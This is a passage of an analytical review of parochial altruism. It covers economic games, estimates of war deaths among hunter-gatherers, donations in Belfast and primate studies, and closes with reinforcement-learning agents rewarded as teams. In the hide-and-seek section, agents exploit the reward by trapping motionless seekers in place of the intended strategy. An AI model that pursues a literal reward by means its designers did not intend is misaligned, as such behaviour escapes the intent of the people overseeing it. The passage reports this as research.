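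| Share of the money available that players gave | No groups | To insiders | To outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 25.6% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Trust game, sending | 39.9% | 48.6% | 33.7% |
| Trust game, returning | 21.8% | 22.4% | 17.6% |

In the public goods game, people gave extra to insiders and treated outsiders just as participants who were not divided into groups treated strangers. In the trust game, they gave outsiders somewhat less than ungrouped participants gave strangers, though the shortfall was too small to distinguish from chance. Corr and colleagues call this kind of shortfall "out-group hate", but people still gave to outsiders, whereas a person with a negative γ would have sent them nothing.

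To test whether generous people were more biased, Corr and colleagues measured bias as the gap between what someone gave insiders and outsiders, divided by the amount given to insiders. Without the division, generous people would look more biased even if everyone gave outsiders the same fraction of what they gave insiders. If that fraction were 65%, someone who gave insiders 40 points would give outsiders 26, a gap of 14, while someone who gave insiders 10 would give outsiders 6.5, a gap of 3.5. Dividing by the amount given to insiders makes the bias 35% for both. Measured this way, bias did not reliably rise or fall with generosity, and people seemed to give outsiders a roughly constant fraction of what they gave insiders.

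With 48 people, this is weak evidence that there is no link. In all three rows of the table, the estimate was that more generous people were more biased. In the public goods game, it implies that someone who gave insiders everything would be 23 percentage points more biased than someone who gave them almost nothing, with a margin of error from about 5 points less biased to 50 points more biased. So the data are compatible with no link and also with a fairly large one.

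Corr and colleagues also recorded a bias of zero for people who gave nothing to anybody, a distortion that Böhm and colleagues' outsider score avoids. The simple gap therefore makes generous people look more parochial by construction, the proportional gap makes them look about as parochial as anyone else, and the outsider score makes them look less parochial. The outsider score seems best for this question, but the proportional gap better describes what outsiders receive when help is costly.

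The results of the personality test that Corr and colleagues gave their participants also support a separation between general generosity and favouring insiders. Agreeableness was the only one of the five standard traits that predicted generosity in general, and agreeable people treated outsiders relatively well. Several other traits were associated with favouring insiders.

A similar problem affects other evidence that altruists are more warlike. Abbink and colleagues (2012) found that people who had cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma later spent more on a contest between two groups of four. Corr and colleagues object that every member of the winning group shared the prize, so the contest was itself a kind of public good, and generous people could be expected to contribute regardless of how they felt about the other group. In Weisel's (2015) *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup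 conflict*, participants could contribute to a pool that excluded outsiders or, at the same cost, to one that helped both groups. Generous participants put slightly more into the exclusive pool than selfish ones did (1.11 tokens out of ten against 0.71). But generous people contribute more overall, which may explain some of the difference.

Definitions also matter in research on oxytocin, a hormone that strengthens people's affinity with their group. In 2010 De Dreu and colleagues reported in *Science* that oxytocin "regulates parochial altruism". According to Weisel, their results link it mainly with love of the in-group, not hatred of the out-group. Corr and colleagues doubt that the results show parochialism at all. The experiment counted giving to a pool for one's own group as parochial altruism, but participants had no equivalent way to give to outsiders, so nobody can tell whether their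 generosity would have stopped at the group's boundary. De Dreu and colleagues argue that strengthening your own group is an indirect way of competing with the other. Corr and colleagues accept this when groups are competing, but say that people who gave to their own group's pool in this experiment were not competing with anyone. In 2015 Ma and colleagues reported that oxytocin had opposite effects on cooperation between groups in people who decided intuitively and people who decided reflectively, so the hormone may not affect everyone the same way.

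### Impulse, fear and retaliation

If hostility to outsiders is an evolved instinct that people normally hold in check, people should do more harm when their self-control is low. De Dreu and colleagues tested this with 95 Dutch students, classified by questionnaire as generous or selfish. Before playing the maximizing-difference game, each student saw 36 colour words on a screen and named the colour of the letters. Half of the students saw words that didn't match their colour, such as "blue" in red letters, while the other half saw words that did. Naming mismatched colours takes concentration and tires people out.

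The tired students gave more to the harmful pool than the other students did, and about the same to the peaceful one. The effect was modest and only narrowly significant (p = 0.03). More of the tired students gave something to both pools over the five decisions (71%, compared with 48% of the rest), but fewer gave only to the harmful pool (one of 49, compared with five of 46). Tired students may simply have paid less attention to which of the two equally profitable pools harmed somebody. De Dreu and colleagues describe the change as a "muddying" of cooperation and aggression.

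The time students took to decide is evidence against an instinct for harm. Quick deciders kept less money for themselves and gave more to the peaceful pool, but speed was almost unrelated to how much they gave to the harmful one (a correlation of −0.07). So helping insiders may be intuitive even if harming outsiders is not. De Dreu and colleagues add that researchers have questioned whether tiring people out makes them more intuitive. In simple giving games, tiring people beforehand usually makes them less generous, whereas occupying their minds while they decide makes them more generous. In a commentary with no new data, Böhm raises the possibility that people evolved an impulse to harm outsiders and now suppress it because relations between groups have become less violent.

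People may also harm outsiders out of fear. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, divided 176 Japanese students by their taste for Klee or Kandinsky and paired each with an insider or an outsider. Each student started with 1,000 yen and had 30 seconds to press a button. The first to press lost 100 yen, made the other lose 500 and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. A student might press out of spite, to leave the other further behind, or out of fear that the other would press first.

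Of the 88 students paired with insiders, 19.3% pressed the button to attack, as did 19.3% of the 88 paired with outsiders. In an earlier version, 32% attacked outsiders and 29% attacked insiders, which is not a reliable difference either. That experiment also included a condition in which only one of the two players had a working button, so that player could not be attacked. One person in 26 pressed it, compared with almost half when both buttons worked.

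Selfish calculation can explain the figures fairly well. An attack costs 100 yen and avoids a loss of 500, so for a player who expects to be quicker, it pays if the chance of being attacked is above 20%. In the earlier version, an attack avoided a loss of 1,000 yen, so the threshold was 10%. As the threshold doubled, the share who attacked fell from around 30% to 19%. Mifune and colleagues conclude that aggression has its own psychological mechanism, separate from cooperation with insiders. However, their sample was only large enough to detect a gap of about 20 percentage points, so they could have missed a small bias against outsiders. The groups were also based on taste in paintings, so they had no history of conflict to make them fear each other. Where two groups have fought before, people may well fear outsiders more than insiders, and that fear alone would produce hostility along group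 lines.

In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues propose a general theory of why people harm outsiders. They argue that people do so to retaliate for harm to their group or because they expect such harm. They see little evidence that people harm outsiders unconditionally, or that harming outsiders accompanies cooperation with insiders. To compare their theory with parochial altruism, they varied how much of a threat the other group posed. Their theory is related to Yamagishi's, which uses reciprocity to explain why people help insiders.

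Retaliation could partly explain the punishment in the 2006 experiment in Papua New Guinea by Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, since the punishers were responding to an offence against their own people. But retaliation alone doesn't explain why they were harsher on offenders from another language group.

### Groups that are neither in nor out

Nearly all these experiments have two groups, so everyone who is not an insider is an outsider. In real life many people fall somewhere in between, such as colleagues in another department. In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) studied such middle groups with 376 participants from two German universities, who took part from home.

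Each insider shared four things with the participant: a preference for Klee or Kandinsky, a university, a session of the experiment and a small team that had completed a task together. An outsider shared none of them, and a member of a middle group shared one or two. In every round, participants chose one of these people's cups in their heads, rolled a die and put a coin into the cup that the rules prescribed for that roll. Nobody else knew the choice or saw the die, so participants could cheat undetected to benefit an insider, though they gained no money by it. With three cups and 30 coins, honest players would put about ten coins in each.

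Participants cheated a little. When the middle group shared the participants' university and taste in painting, insiders got about 1.8 coins more than their fair share of ten, members of the middle group got 0.3 fewer and outsiders got 1.5 fewer. Middle groups that shared only one of these lost about as much as the outsiders did, roughly one coin in ten. In the treatment that included a middle group from the start, participants at first took coins about equally from the middle group and the outsiders. They favoured the middle group only in the second half, after rereading the instructions.

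Houf and Schwieren's data don't establish their inference that people need at least two things in common with a group before they stop treating it as an out-group. The four kinds of middle group lost different amounts, but chance could easily account for the differences (p = 0.45 for a test of whether participants treated the four differently). Each thing in common may simply improve treatment a little.

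The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people carry one fixed weight for everyone outside the group. A person with a single γ for all outsiders would have no reason to take more from one kind than from another. Study 5 of Böhm and colleagues points the same way, because the same person's outsider score depended on which groups the choice involved. But the way participants divided the coins isn't evidence of hatred. There were exactly 30 coins, so an extra one for an insider had to come from somebody else. Even participants who wished outsiders well would take coins from them if they cared more about insiders.

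### How often people choose harm that they could avoid

When Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv introduced the maximizing-difference game in 2008, their participants gave more to the peaceful pool than to the harmful one. Halevy and colleagues argued that societies could reduce conflict by directing people's altruism towards causes within their own group. De Dreu and colleagues and Corr and colleagues both cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu as evidence that people favour insiders mainly to benefit them, and less to hurt outsiders. De Dreu co-wrote two of these three papers, so they are not fully independent. Mifune and colleagues, reviewing studies of the game, say that participants rarely choose the harmful option.

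The Dutch students harmed outsiders too often for "rarely" to be accurate. On average they put €4.30 of their €10 into the peaceful pool and €2.11 into the harmful one, so a third of what they gave did avoidable harm. Over five decisions, 63 of the 95 used the harmful pool at least once, although only six used it exclusively.

Harm was about as common in an experiment whose victims could not retaliate. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, put 144 Swiss students into groups of three and gave each student 30 units of money in each of six rounds. A third of the students were in groups that could harm another group, and these students could keep their money or divide it among three projects.

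- Project A doubled each unit and shared the result among the giver's group.
- Project B did the same, but took the extra unit from the other group.
- Project C destroyed the unit and also took one from the other group.

On average, these students put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. They gave the harmful projects 30 to 40% of what they didn't keep, even though A helped their own group just as much as B. Cacault and colleagues found much more harm than Halevy and colleagues had. They think this is because their victims couldn't retaliate, since people who expect retaliation may hold back. But the Dutch students could harm each other and still gave a third to the harmful pool. Cacault and colleagues also had no condition in which the victims could respond, so their explanation remains a guess.

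Afterwards the students explained their choices. Thirty-three of the 48 had used B. Twelve of them said they wanted to harm the other group while benefiting their own, and five simply wanted to harm it. Six thought B was the safest or most profitable project, and three said they were indifferent between A and B. The others gave no clear reason, were testing the project or had followed their group.

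The answers about C raise some doubt about how carefully students thought about their choices. C takes no more from the victims than B does and, unlike B, gives the student's own group nothing. Someone who hated the other group should therefore still prefer B, unless they disliked their own group too. Yet 18 of the 48 students used C at least once, and 11 of them said they did so to harm the other group. Cacault and colleagues point out that most of the 18 used it more than once, so it probably wasn't a mistake. Some people may enjoy doing harm for its own sake, which would be a separate motive from helping insiders. Others may have been curious about an option the experimenter gave them.

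The option to do harm also seemed to sustain cooperation within groups. In groups with only project A, contributions fell by about 1.9 units a round. In groups that also had B and C, total contributions fell by only about half a unit a round and were 21% higher over the whole game (p = 0.065). However, part of that total went into C, which helped nobody. If we count only A and B, the difference over the whole game could be due to chance, and a weak difference appears only in the last three rounds. Members of the victimised groups kept contributing to each other regardless of how much the other group took from them.

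Weisel had 144 Israeli students play both the maximizing-difference game and its positive variant, in which the between-group pool helps outsiders instead of hurting them. Students who gave to the harmful pool in one game tended to withhold help from outsiders in the other (the correlations were 0.48 and 0.72, depending on the order), so harming outsiders and withholding help from them seem to express related attitudes. People's previous choices can also greatly reduce avoidable harm. The half of the students who played the harmful game after the helpful one did less harm than the half who played it first.

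Weisel also asked students how much they cared about their own group, on a scale from 1 to 7. He estimated that a student who scored 7 would put about 2.6 of ten tokens into the harmful pool when the harmful game came first, but only 0.7 when it came second. Attachment to the group thus went with harm to outsiders only if students hadn't already had a chance to help them. Weisel suggests that students learned from the helpful game to see helping only insiders as the unfriendly choice, so those with some ill will settled for that in the harmful game too. He recommends student exchanges and similar contacts before groups have a chance to clash. The experiment used groups named after shapes and lasted one session, so it is unknown whether the effect would hold in a real dispute.

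The table compares the experiments. I calculated the Israeli figures from Weisel's estimates for a student with average attachment to the group.

| Students | Share of contributed money that went to harmful options |
|---|---|
| Dutch, victims could also do harm | 33% |
| Swiss, victims could not respond | 30–40% |
| Israeli, harmful game first | about 38% |
| Israeli, harmful game after the helpful one | about 13% |

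The harmful pool could receive a third of the money without anyone hating outsiders. People who are indifferent to outsiders may split their money evenly between the pools, and if two thirds of the money came from them and the rest from people who avoided harm, the harmful pool would receive exactly a third. Indifference doesn't fully explain the Swiss students' choices, since 17 of the 48 said they had used project B to harm the other group. But B cost them no more than A would have. They spent about 1 of their 30 units on project C, which took one unit from outsiders for each unit spent and did nothing for insiders.

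## Whether conflict between groups makes their members more cooperative

Groups in laboratory games last about an hour, and nobody gets hurt. Choi and Bowles's theory is about wars that killed people, so testing it also requires evidence from outside the laboratory. Their model works only if fighting between early human groups was deadly enough to affect which traits spread. In the cultural version of the model, living through conflict should also make people more generous to insiders and more hostile to outsiders.

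### How many hunter-gatherers died in war

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, estimated what share of hunter-gatherer deaths came from war. He counted as war any event in which several members of one group set out to injure one or more members of another, including ambushes and revenge killings. After discarding unreliable and unrepresentative sources, he had 15 estimates from archaeology and eight from ethnographic and historical records. Each set averaged 14%, about four times the 3.6% in the warlike state of the 2007 simulation.

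The estimates vary widely. Bowles's figure is 46% for one burial site in Nubia but 3% for another site nearby from the same period. It is 30% for the Ache of Paraguay and 4% for the Anbara of northern Australia.

Bowles also worked out when altruism could spread through war. In his model, a group has a probability k of fighting another group in each generation. The losing group disappears, and the winners split in two to fill both places. If we rearrange his condition, a trait that lowers a person's expected number of children by a fraction c spreads when

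c < 2kλ × [F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

Here λ is how steeply a group's chance of winning rises with its share of altruists, F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them, and n is the number of people in a group.

If half of the groups that fight disappear and everyone in them dies, a war death rate of 14% means that k is 0.28. Suppose that groups have 26 people, F is 0.08, and λ is 0.5, so that 10 percentage points more altruists raise a group's chance of winning by 5 points. Altruism can then spread if it reduces a person's expected number of children by less than about 3.5%. The group's better chance of winning makes up for about 1.1 of those 3.5 points for the altruist, so altruism is a real sacrifice only if the reduction is above 1.1%. The 3.5% limit is proportional to the death rate, so an estimate of 7% instead of 14% would lower it to about 1.8%.

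Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands*, thought that war was much less important. They studied 148 episodes of lethal violence in 21 mobile forager societies, drawn systematically from a standard sample of the world's cultures. People acting alone committed more than half of the killings. Almost two-thirds of the episodes resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal quarrels, such as rivalry over a particular woman. According to a review on the website Peaceful Societies, the violence in about half of the societies involved only single individuals.

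Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Fry and Söderberg looked at the share of killings that were acts of war, while Bowles looked at the share of all deaths caused by war. War could account for a minority of killings and still cause many deaths. But this can't explain the whole difference. If a third of killings were acts of war and war caused 14% of deaths, then killings would cause 42% of all deaths. That is hard to believe of most foraging societies, unless each act of war typically killed several people.

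They also define war differently. If three men from one band kill a man from another to avenge a brother, Bowles counts it as war. In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) complains that Fry and Söderberg would call it a feud or a personal dispute. He argues that the motive is irrelevant to evolution, and that it matters only that members of one group cooperated to kill a member of another. That is reasonable, but in his model the winners also take over the losers' places, which may not happen after a single revenge killing.

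The samples also differ. Fry and Söderberg left out settled hunter-gatherers, whom Bowles included. Some of these groups fought a lot, and Bowles estimates that warfare caused 23% of deaths at 30 sites in British Columbia. He argues that settled foragers were common before farmers took over the richest land. He adds that every society in Fry and Söderberg's sample lived under a state, which would have suppressed fighting, and in a stable climate. The climate before about 12,000 years ago was much more volatile and often drove groups into contact with strangers. Only the Tiwi of northern Australia are in both samples. Fry and Söderberg treat them as exceptionally violent, but Bowles's figure for them, 10%, is below his average.

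Fry and Söderberg objected that Bowles had included deaths in conflicts with people who were not hunter-gatherers. Bowles replied that this affected two of his 23 estimates, and that dropping them would lower the average only from 14% to 13%. The age of his evidence is a bigger problem. The simulation represents life from about 125,000 years ago, but none of the archaeological sites is older than about 16,000 years. The site with the earliest dates, Gobero in Niger, showed no war deaths. So in some foraging societies war was deadly enough to fit the model, but we don't know how typical those societies were for most of that period.

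### Generosity after war

In *Cooperation and conflict*, Silva and Mace (2014) describe three studies of how war affects the people who live through it.

- In Burundi, Voors and colleagues (2012) found that the people who had suffered most in the conflict between Hutus and Tutsis were more likely to give money to an anonymous member of their community.
- In Georgia and Sierra Leone, Bauer and colleagues (2014) found that teenagers shared more equally with insiders than with outsiders, but younger children and adults did not.
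- In Israel, Gneezy and Fessler (2011) had elderly people in Tel Aviv play bargaining games before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war, they were more likely to reject unfair offers, and they returned more money to people who had trusted them with a lot. Their own opening offers did not change.

Silva and Mace object that people in these studies never dealt with members of the group they had been in conflict with. The Burundians did not know whether the recipient belonged to their own ethnic group, the outsiders in the 2014 study were children from another school, and the Israeli study had no outsiders. So the results may show that war makes people more generous, or stricter about fairness, but we can learn little from them about hostility to the enemy.

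Böhm and colleagues measured both preferences among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia that regularly has deadly conflicts with its neighbours. They compared 61 people who lived near hostile groups at the border with 50 who lived several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54% of the border residents had been involved in violent conflict, compared with 16% of those inland.

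The border residents were more altruistic than the inland residents towards an unknown fellow Nyangatom, by 0.40 standard deviations (p = 0.038). At that difference, a randomly chosen border resident would score higher than a randomly chosen inland resident about 61% of the time. But the border residents were no more parochial when they divided money between a Nyangatom and a member of a particular hostile group (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, p = 0.72). These results fit the prediction that conflict makes people more altruistic, but not the prediction that it makes them more parochial.

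The test of parochialism had little chance of finding an effect, however, because 100 of the 111 participants were weakly parochial. Inland people took less part in the conflict but may have seen it as just as intense. The small number of strongly parochial participants is also striking, since violence has directly affected most Nyangatom, for instance through the death or injury of a relative.

We also can't be sure that living near the border made people more altruistic, because altruistic people may be more willing to live there or to fight. Among the more parochial participants, those with higher altruism scores were more likely to have been involved in recent conflict. This link was weaker among the more universalist participants. Böhm and colleagues suggest that parochial altruists may be choosing to take part. That would support the 2007 model's assumption about who fights, but it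 wouldn't show that fighting makes people more altruistic.

Because the Nyangatom all faced a serious enemy, Böhm and colleagues then varied how much conflict people perceived. They asked 236 Americans to rate the conflict between five pairs of groups, including men and women, Christians and Muslims, and Republicans and Democrats. Each participant then divided money in two settings, one with the pair they had rated highest for conflict and one with the pair they had rated lowest.

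This time parochialism differed but altruism did not. Outsider scores were 18.5 for the high-conflict pair and 21.2 for the low-conflict pair, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Altruism scores were 24.7 and 25.1, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference in parochialism is tiny. Among the football fans in the same series of studies, 2.6 points on the outsider score corresponded to about 16 cents of the €10 that each fan could put into the harmful pool. The comparison also doesn't show that conflict caused the difference. People may favour fellow Democrats over Republicans more than they favour women over men because they chose their party, and people who already dislike a group may see more conflict with it.

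The two studies together support each prediction once, in different places, and neither found altruism and parochialism rising together. Böhm and colleagues suggest that altruism responds to involvement in conflict, while parochialism responds to how intense people think the conflict is. That is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results. They also note that altruism was generally higher in the samples with less exposure to violence, which counts against conflict making people more altruistic everywhere. (Those samples were German and American, so they differed from the Nyangatom in many other ways.)

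### Donations and lost letters in Belfast

Silva and Mace ran two experiments among Catholics and Protestants in Belfast to observe real behaviour towards a real rival. They first surveyed 940 people in 22 neighbourhoods, paying each £5, and asked whether the other side had ever attacked or threatened them. They then gave 466 of these people the chance to donate some or all of the money to one recipient, either a local Catholic primary school, a local Protestant primary school or the charity Save the Children. The participants didn't know this was an experiment. Silva and Mace also dropped more than 800 stamped letters on pavements, addressed to fictional charities called CatholicAID, ProtestantAID and CancerAID, and counted how many arrived.

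| Recipient | People who donated | Letters returned |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral charity | 76.6% | 65.3% |
| Own group | 76.1% | 62.5% |
| Other group | 51.5% | 53.3% |

People treated their own group about as well as a neutral charity and the other group worse, so the bias in this case was a penalty for outsiders.

Experience of the conflict made the penalty larger. The people who felt least threatened had a 64% chance of donating to the other side's school, compared with 20% for those who felt most threatened. Letters to the other side's charity had a 70% chance of being returned in the least threatened neighbourhoods and a 30% chance in the most threatened ones. Threat was not reliably linked to help for insiders. The estimates lean slightly towards more help for donations and less for letters, both with wide margins of error. A moderate increase in generosity to insiders is therefore possible,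 but there is little evidence for one.

Wealth mattered more than conflict for helping in general. People returned 72% of letters in the least deprived neighbourhoods, compared with 48% in the most deprived. Silva and Mace warn that earlier studies may have mistaken differences in wealth for effects of war. They controlled for income, education and several other characteristics, but their own comparison has a similar weakness, since less generous people might live in more threatened places for reasons unrelated to the conflict.

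In December 2012, Belfast City Council voted to fly the Union flag on only 18 days a year, and protests by Protestants led to months of violence. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, had run the donation experiment in two of the affected neighbourhoods in May 2012. They repeated it during the riots in January 2013 and again that May and June, which let them study change over time.

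During the riots, people gave £1.03 less of their £5 than before (margin of error 24p to £1.83). Donations to all three kinds of recipient fell. Those to people's own side fell most, by £1.23, although the margin of error for that fall includes zero. After the riots, donations to people's own side rose by £1.04. We would expect the opposite pattern if conflict made people more generous to their own side.

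But there were only 49 donations before the riots, or about 16 for each kind of recipient. The riots also raised people's sense of threat only slightly. Comparing May with January may have exaggerated the fall, because people often have less money to spare after Christmas. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since donations were still below their original level the following May and June.

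Giving to a primary school does little to help win a street fight, and Silva and Mace suggest that an outside threat may increase only behaviour that helps to meet it, such as joining an army. This would preserve the war account only in a narrower form than Choi and Bowles proposed. In their simulation, the people who fight also contribute to the public good in peacetime. Someone who becomes brave in a war but no more generous to neighbours is closer to Lehmann and Feldman's brave man than to Choi and Bowles's altruist.

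### Perceived need in Colombia

Pisor and Ross (2023) review the evidence in *Parochial altruism: What it is and why it varies* and argue that parochial altruism varies a lot between individuals, situations and groups. They list access to resources and cultural institutions among the influences on behaviour, and warn that how much variation researchers report depends partly on their expectations and methods.

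Ross and Pisor also compared two Colombian communities, one on the coast and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside the Emberá, an Indigenous people. They showed each participant photographs of every adult in the community, and 230 people played three games.

- In the giving game, players could keep their coins or give them to anyone in the photographs.
- In the taking game, there was a 500-peso coin on every photograph, and players could take it or leave it for that person.
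- In the reduction game, players could pay 1,000 pesos to make somebody else lose 4,000.

The reduction game is the clearest test of hatred because players had to spend their own money to harm others. They spent 16% of it on the coast and 9% inland, and ethnicity did not predict whom they targeted. In the giving game, both ethnic groups favoured their own members in both communities.

In the taking game, inland Afrocolombians and Emberá both took more coins from the other group than from their own. On the coast, Afrocolombians left coins for Emberá at least as often as for fellow Afrocolombians.

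Ross and Pisor attribute the difference to views about who was poor. In both places, people told the researchers that it was right to take from those who could afford it. On the coast, everyone agreed that the Emberá, who lived beside a landfill, were worse off. Inland, many Afrocolombians thought the Emberá were doing well because a richer Emberá community lived on a reserve nearby. They were wrong about their own neighbours, as Afrocolombian households were about 3.7 times as wealthy as Emberá ones in both communities, and the income gap was larger inland than on the coast.

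This shows that how much the same two peoples favour their own can differ a lot from place to place, even when they are not at war. But need can't explain all of the favouritism, because both peoples still favoured their own in the giving game after Ross and Pisor accounted for wealth, food security, kinship and marriage. Their conclusion that identity itself is not the cause therefore seems too strong. They also studied only two communities, which differed in other ways. For example, the two peoples are closer in number inland, which might make them more wary of each other. The evidence that inland Afrocolombians thought the Emberá were well off comes from informal conversations, not from the interviews after the games.

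### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Because there is so little direct evidence about early humans, researchers often turn to our closest living relatives. Glowacki's *Myths About the Evolution of War* describes a debate over whether war is ancient or recent, in which the arguments often rely on other animals and recent hunter-gatherers.

Chimpanzees fit the war account fairly well. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of fieldwork showing that chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territories and sometimes kill their neighbours. In nine communities, attacks by other groups killed between 69 and 287 of every 100,000 chimpanzees a year, which is comparable to rates among human hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Winning can benefit a community. The Ngogo community in Uganda greatly expanded its territory after ten years of fatal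 attacks on a neighbouring one, and in several places females with larger territories gave birth more often.

Conflict also seems to bring chimpanzees together. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast travel in larger parties and split up less often when defending their territory more intensely. Males there also attack groupmates less when they take part in patrols and encounters with neighbours. Captive chimpanzees became more cohesive when researchers simulated a threat from outsiders. This experiment is better evidence that conflict increases cooperation than any of the human field studies.

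Conflict between chimpanzee groups is weaker evidence of altruism, because chimpanzees avoid fair fights. When researchers played the call of a strange male, only parties with at least three males approached, and models of such contests suggest that a party attacks when it outnumbers its opponents by about 1.5 to 1. This supports Choi and Bowles's assumption that evenly matched groups don't fight, but not the heavy losses that fighters suffer in their model. Lemoine and colleagues call chimpanzees' behaviour parochial cooperation because there is no evidence that animals other than humans sacrifice themselves in conflicts between groups.

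Western chimpanzees tend to stay together more than eastern ones but kill outsiders less often. Lemoine and colleagues think larger, more stable parties leave fewer lone chimpanzees to attack, but they can't tell whether cohesion reduces killing or the low risk of being killed encourages more chimpanzees to help defend the group.

Bonobos are more tolerant of other groups than chimpanzees are. Researchers know of no encounter between bonobo groups that ended in a killing. Neighbouring groups share much of their range, some bonobos share food with outsiders, and females from different groups sometimes join forces against a common target. Aggression and stress hormones still rise during encounters. Bonobos also groom, share food and form alliances within their groups, so these kinds of cooperation do not depend on lethal conflict. It is unclear whether chimpanzees cooperate better than bonobos.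 They did in a field experiment on defence against predators, but studies in captivity have found the opposite.

Humans are equally closely related to chimpanzees and bonobos. Lemoine and colleagues think that the common ancestor of all three probably had the beginnings of parochial altruism and that bonobos lost them. This explanation needs only one evolutionary change, whereas if the ancestor lacked the trait, chimpanzees and humans must each have acquired it separately. But it assumes that humans have an evolved tendency towards parochial altruism, which is the point in dispute. If we leave humans out, the evidence from chimpanzees and bonobos fits an ancestor with the trait as well as one without it. Lemoine and colleagues accept that we may never know whether humans and chimpanzees inherited the behaviour or evolved it independently.

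## How learning agents rewarded as teams treat outsiders

Researchers can train two matched populations of learning agents, one to serve its own group and the other to serve everybody, which they can't do with people. The best-known experiments with teams of agents are contests that only one team can win. But mixed-motive games, in which every team could prosper, are a better test of whether group reward itself leads to hostility.

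### Contests that only one team can win

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At each step, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and every seeker received the opposite. For the first 40% of the game, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received a reward, so the hiders had time to prepare.

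The agents got no reward for using boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both. After about 25 million games, hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, seekers were using ramps to climb into the shelters, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps away and lock them. Hiders also shared the work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

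The rules made each team's gain the other's loss. That fully explains why the teams worked against each other, so an experiment like this can't show whether group reward makes agents hostile. When the hiders' average reward is 1, the seekers' is −1, and the difference between the two averages is always twice the hiders' reward. Group reward and relative group reward therefore favour the same behaviour. With equal teams, system reward would always be zero, and the agents would learn nothing from it.

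In one variant of hide-and-seek, seekers received a reward of 3 for every food pellet that any of them collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to close the trap. Blocking off the food would have earned the hiders just as much, but the reward counted only the pellets, so they had no reason to prefer the method that left the seekers free.

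Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek agents learned other tasks faster, such as remembering a location or building a shelter. The agents did slightly better than untrained ones on three of five tasks. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused their general way of perceiving the game, not the skills they had learned in it. All five tasks involved a single agent, so they don't show whether hiders would still trap others in a game where trapping them earned nothing.

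### When winning makes harm more rewarding

A contest can also change how much an agent values setting an opponent back. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player can "tag" an opponent, which sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying.

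Jaderberg and colleagues wanted each agent to maximise its team's chance of winning. But agents that received only a 1 for a win and a −1 for a loss learned nothing, because they couldn't tell from a single number which of thousands of actions had helped. So the researchers gave each agent internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. They trained 30 agents at once and regularly compared pairs of them. If one agent was losing to the other, it copied the other's behaviour and internal rewards, and the program then sometimes raised or lowered those rewards by 20%.

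During training, the internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag shrank in relative terms. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag both doubled. Nobody told the agents to value tagging more, but agents that did tended to win, and others copied them. This resembles the selection between teams that could make agents hostile.

However, Jaderberg and colleagues had made the reward for tagging positive from the start. Changes of 20% up or down can't make a positive number negative, so selection could change only how much the agents valued tagging. Tagging also helps agents recover a flag, so the larger reward doesn't mean that they would tag opponents when it didn't help them win.

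The agents' hostility wasn't tied to particular individuals either. For every match, the program drew four agents from the population and assigned them to the teams at random, so an agent's opponent in one match could be its teammate in the next. The agents also played well with human teammates, whom they had never met in training.

The agents' teamwork carried over to a game without opponents. Pairs trained only on capture the flag collected 37 flags per match in this game, compared with 44 for pairs trained specifically for it and 14 for the scripted players that come with Quake. Because the game had no outsiders, it could not test whether hostility also carries over.

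### Alliances at a third player's expense

When more than two players compete, some of them can gain by helping each other even if the total reward stays the same. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) examines such games in which two players face a social dilemma once a third player's behaviour is fixed. These dilemmas were common in randomly generated games, and agents that learned by gradually adjusting their behaviour to increase their reward handled them badly.

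Suppose A can give up 1 point of reward to give B 2, B can do the same for A, and each act of help takes 1 point from C, so the three rewards always sum to zero.

| Choices | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A helps | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Both help | +1 | +1 | −2 |

If A and B each receive only their own reward, they face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so both refuse to help. C loses nothing, but only because A and B can't cooperate. Group reward for A and B would solve their dilemma, because every act of help adds 1 to their joint total. Both would then help, and C would lose 2.

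### Aggression between agents that have no team

Agents rewarded individually can also become aggressive, which makes them a useful comparison. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to gather apples. An agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it ate, and the apples grew back after a while. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a set time. Hits did not directly change either agent's reward.

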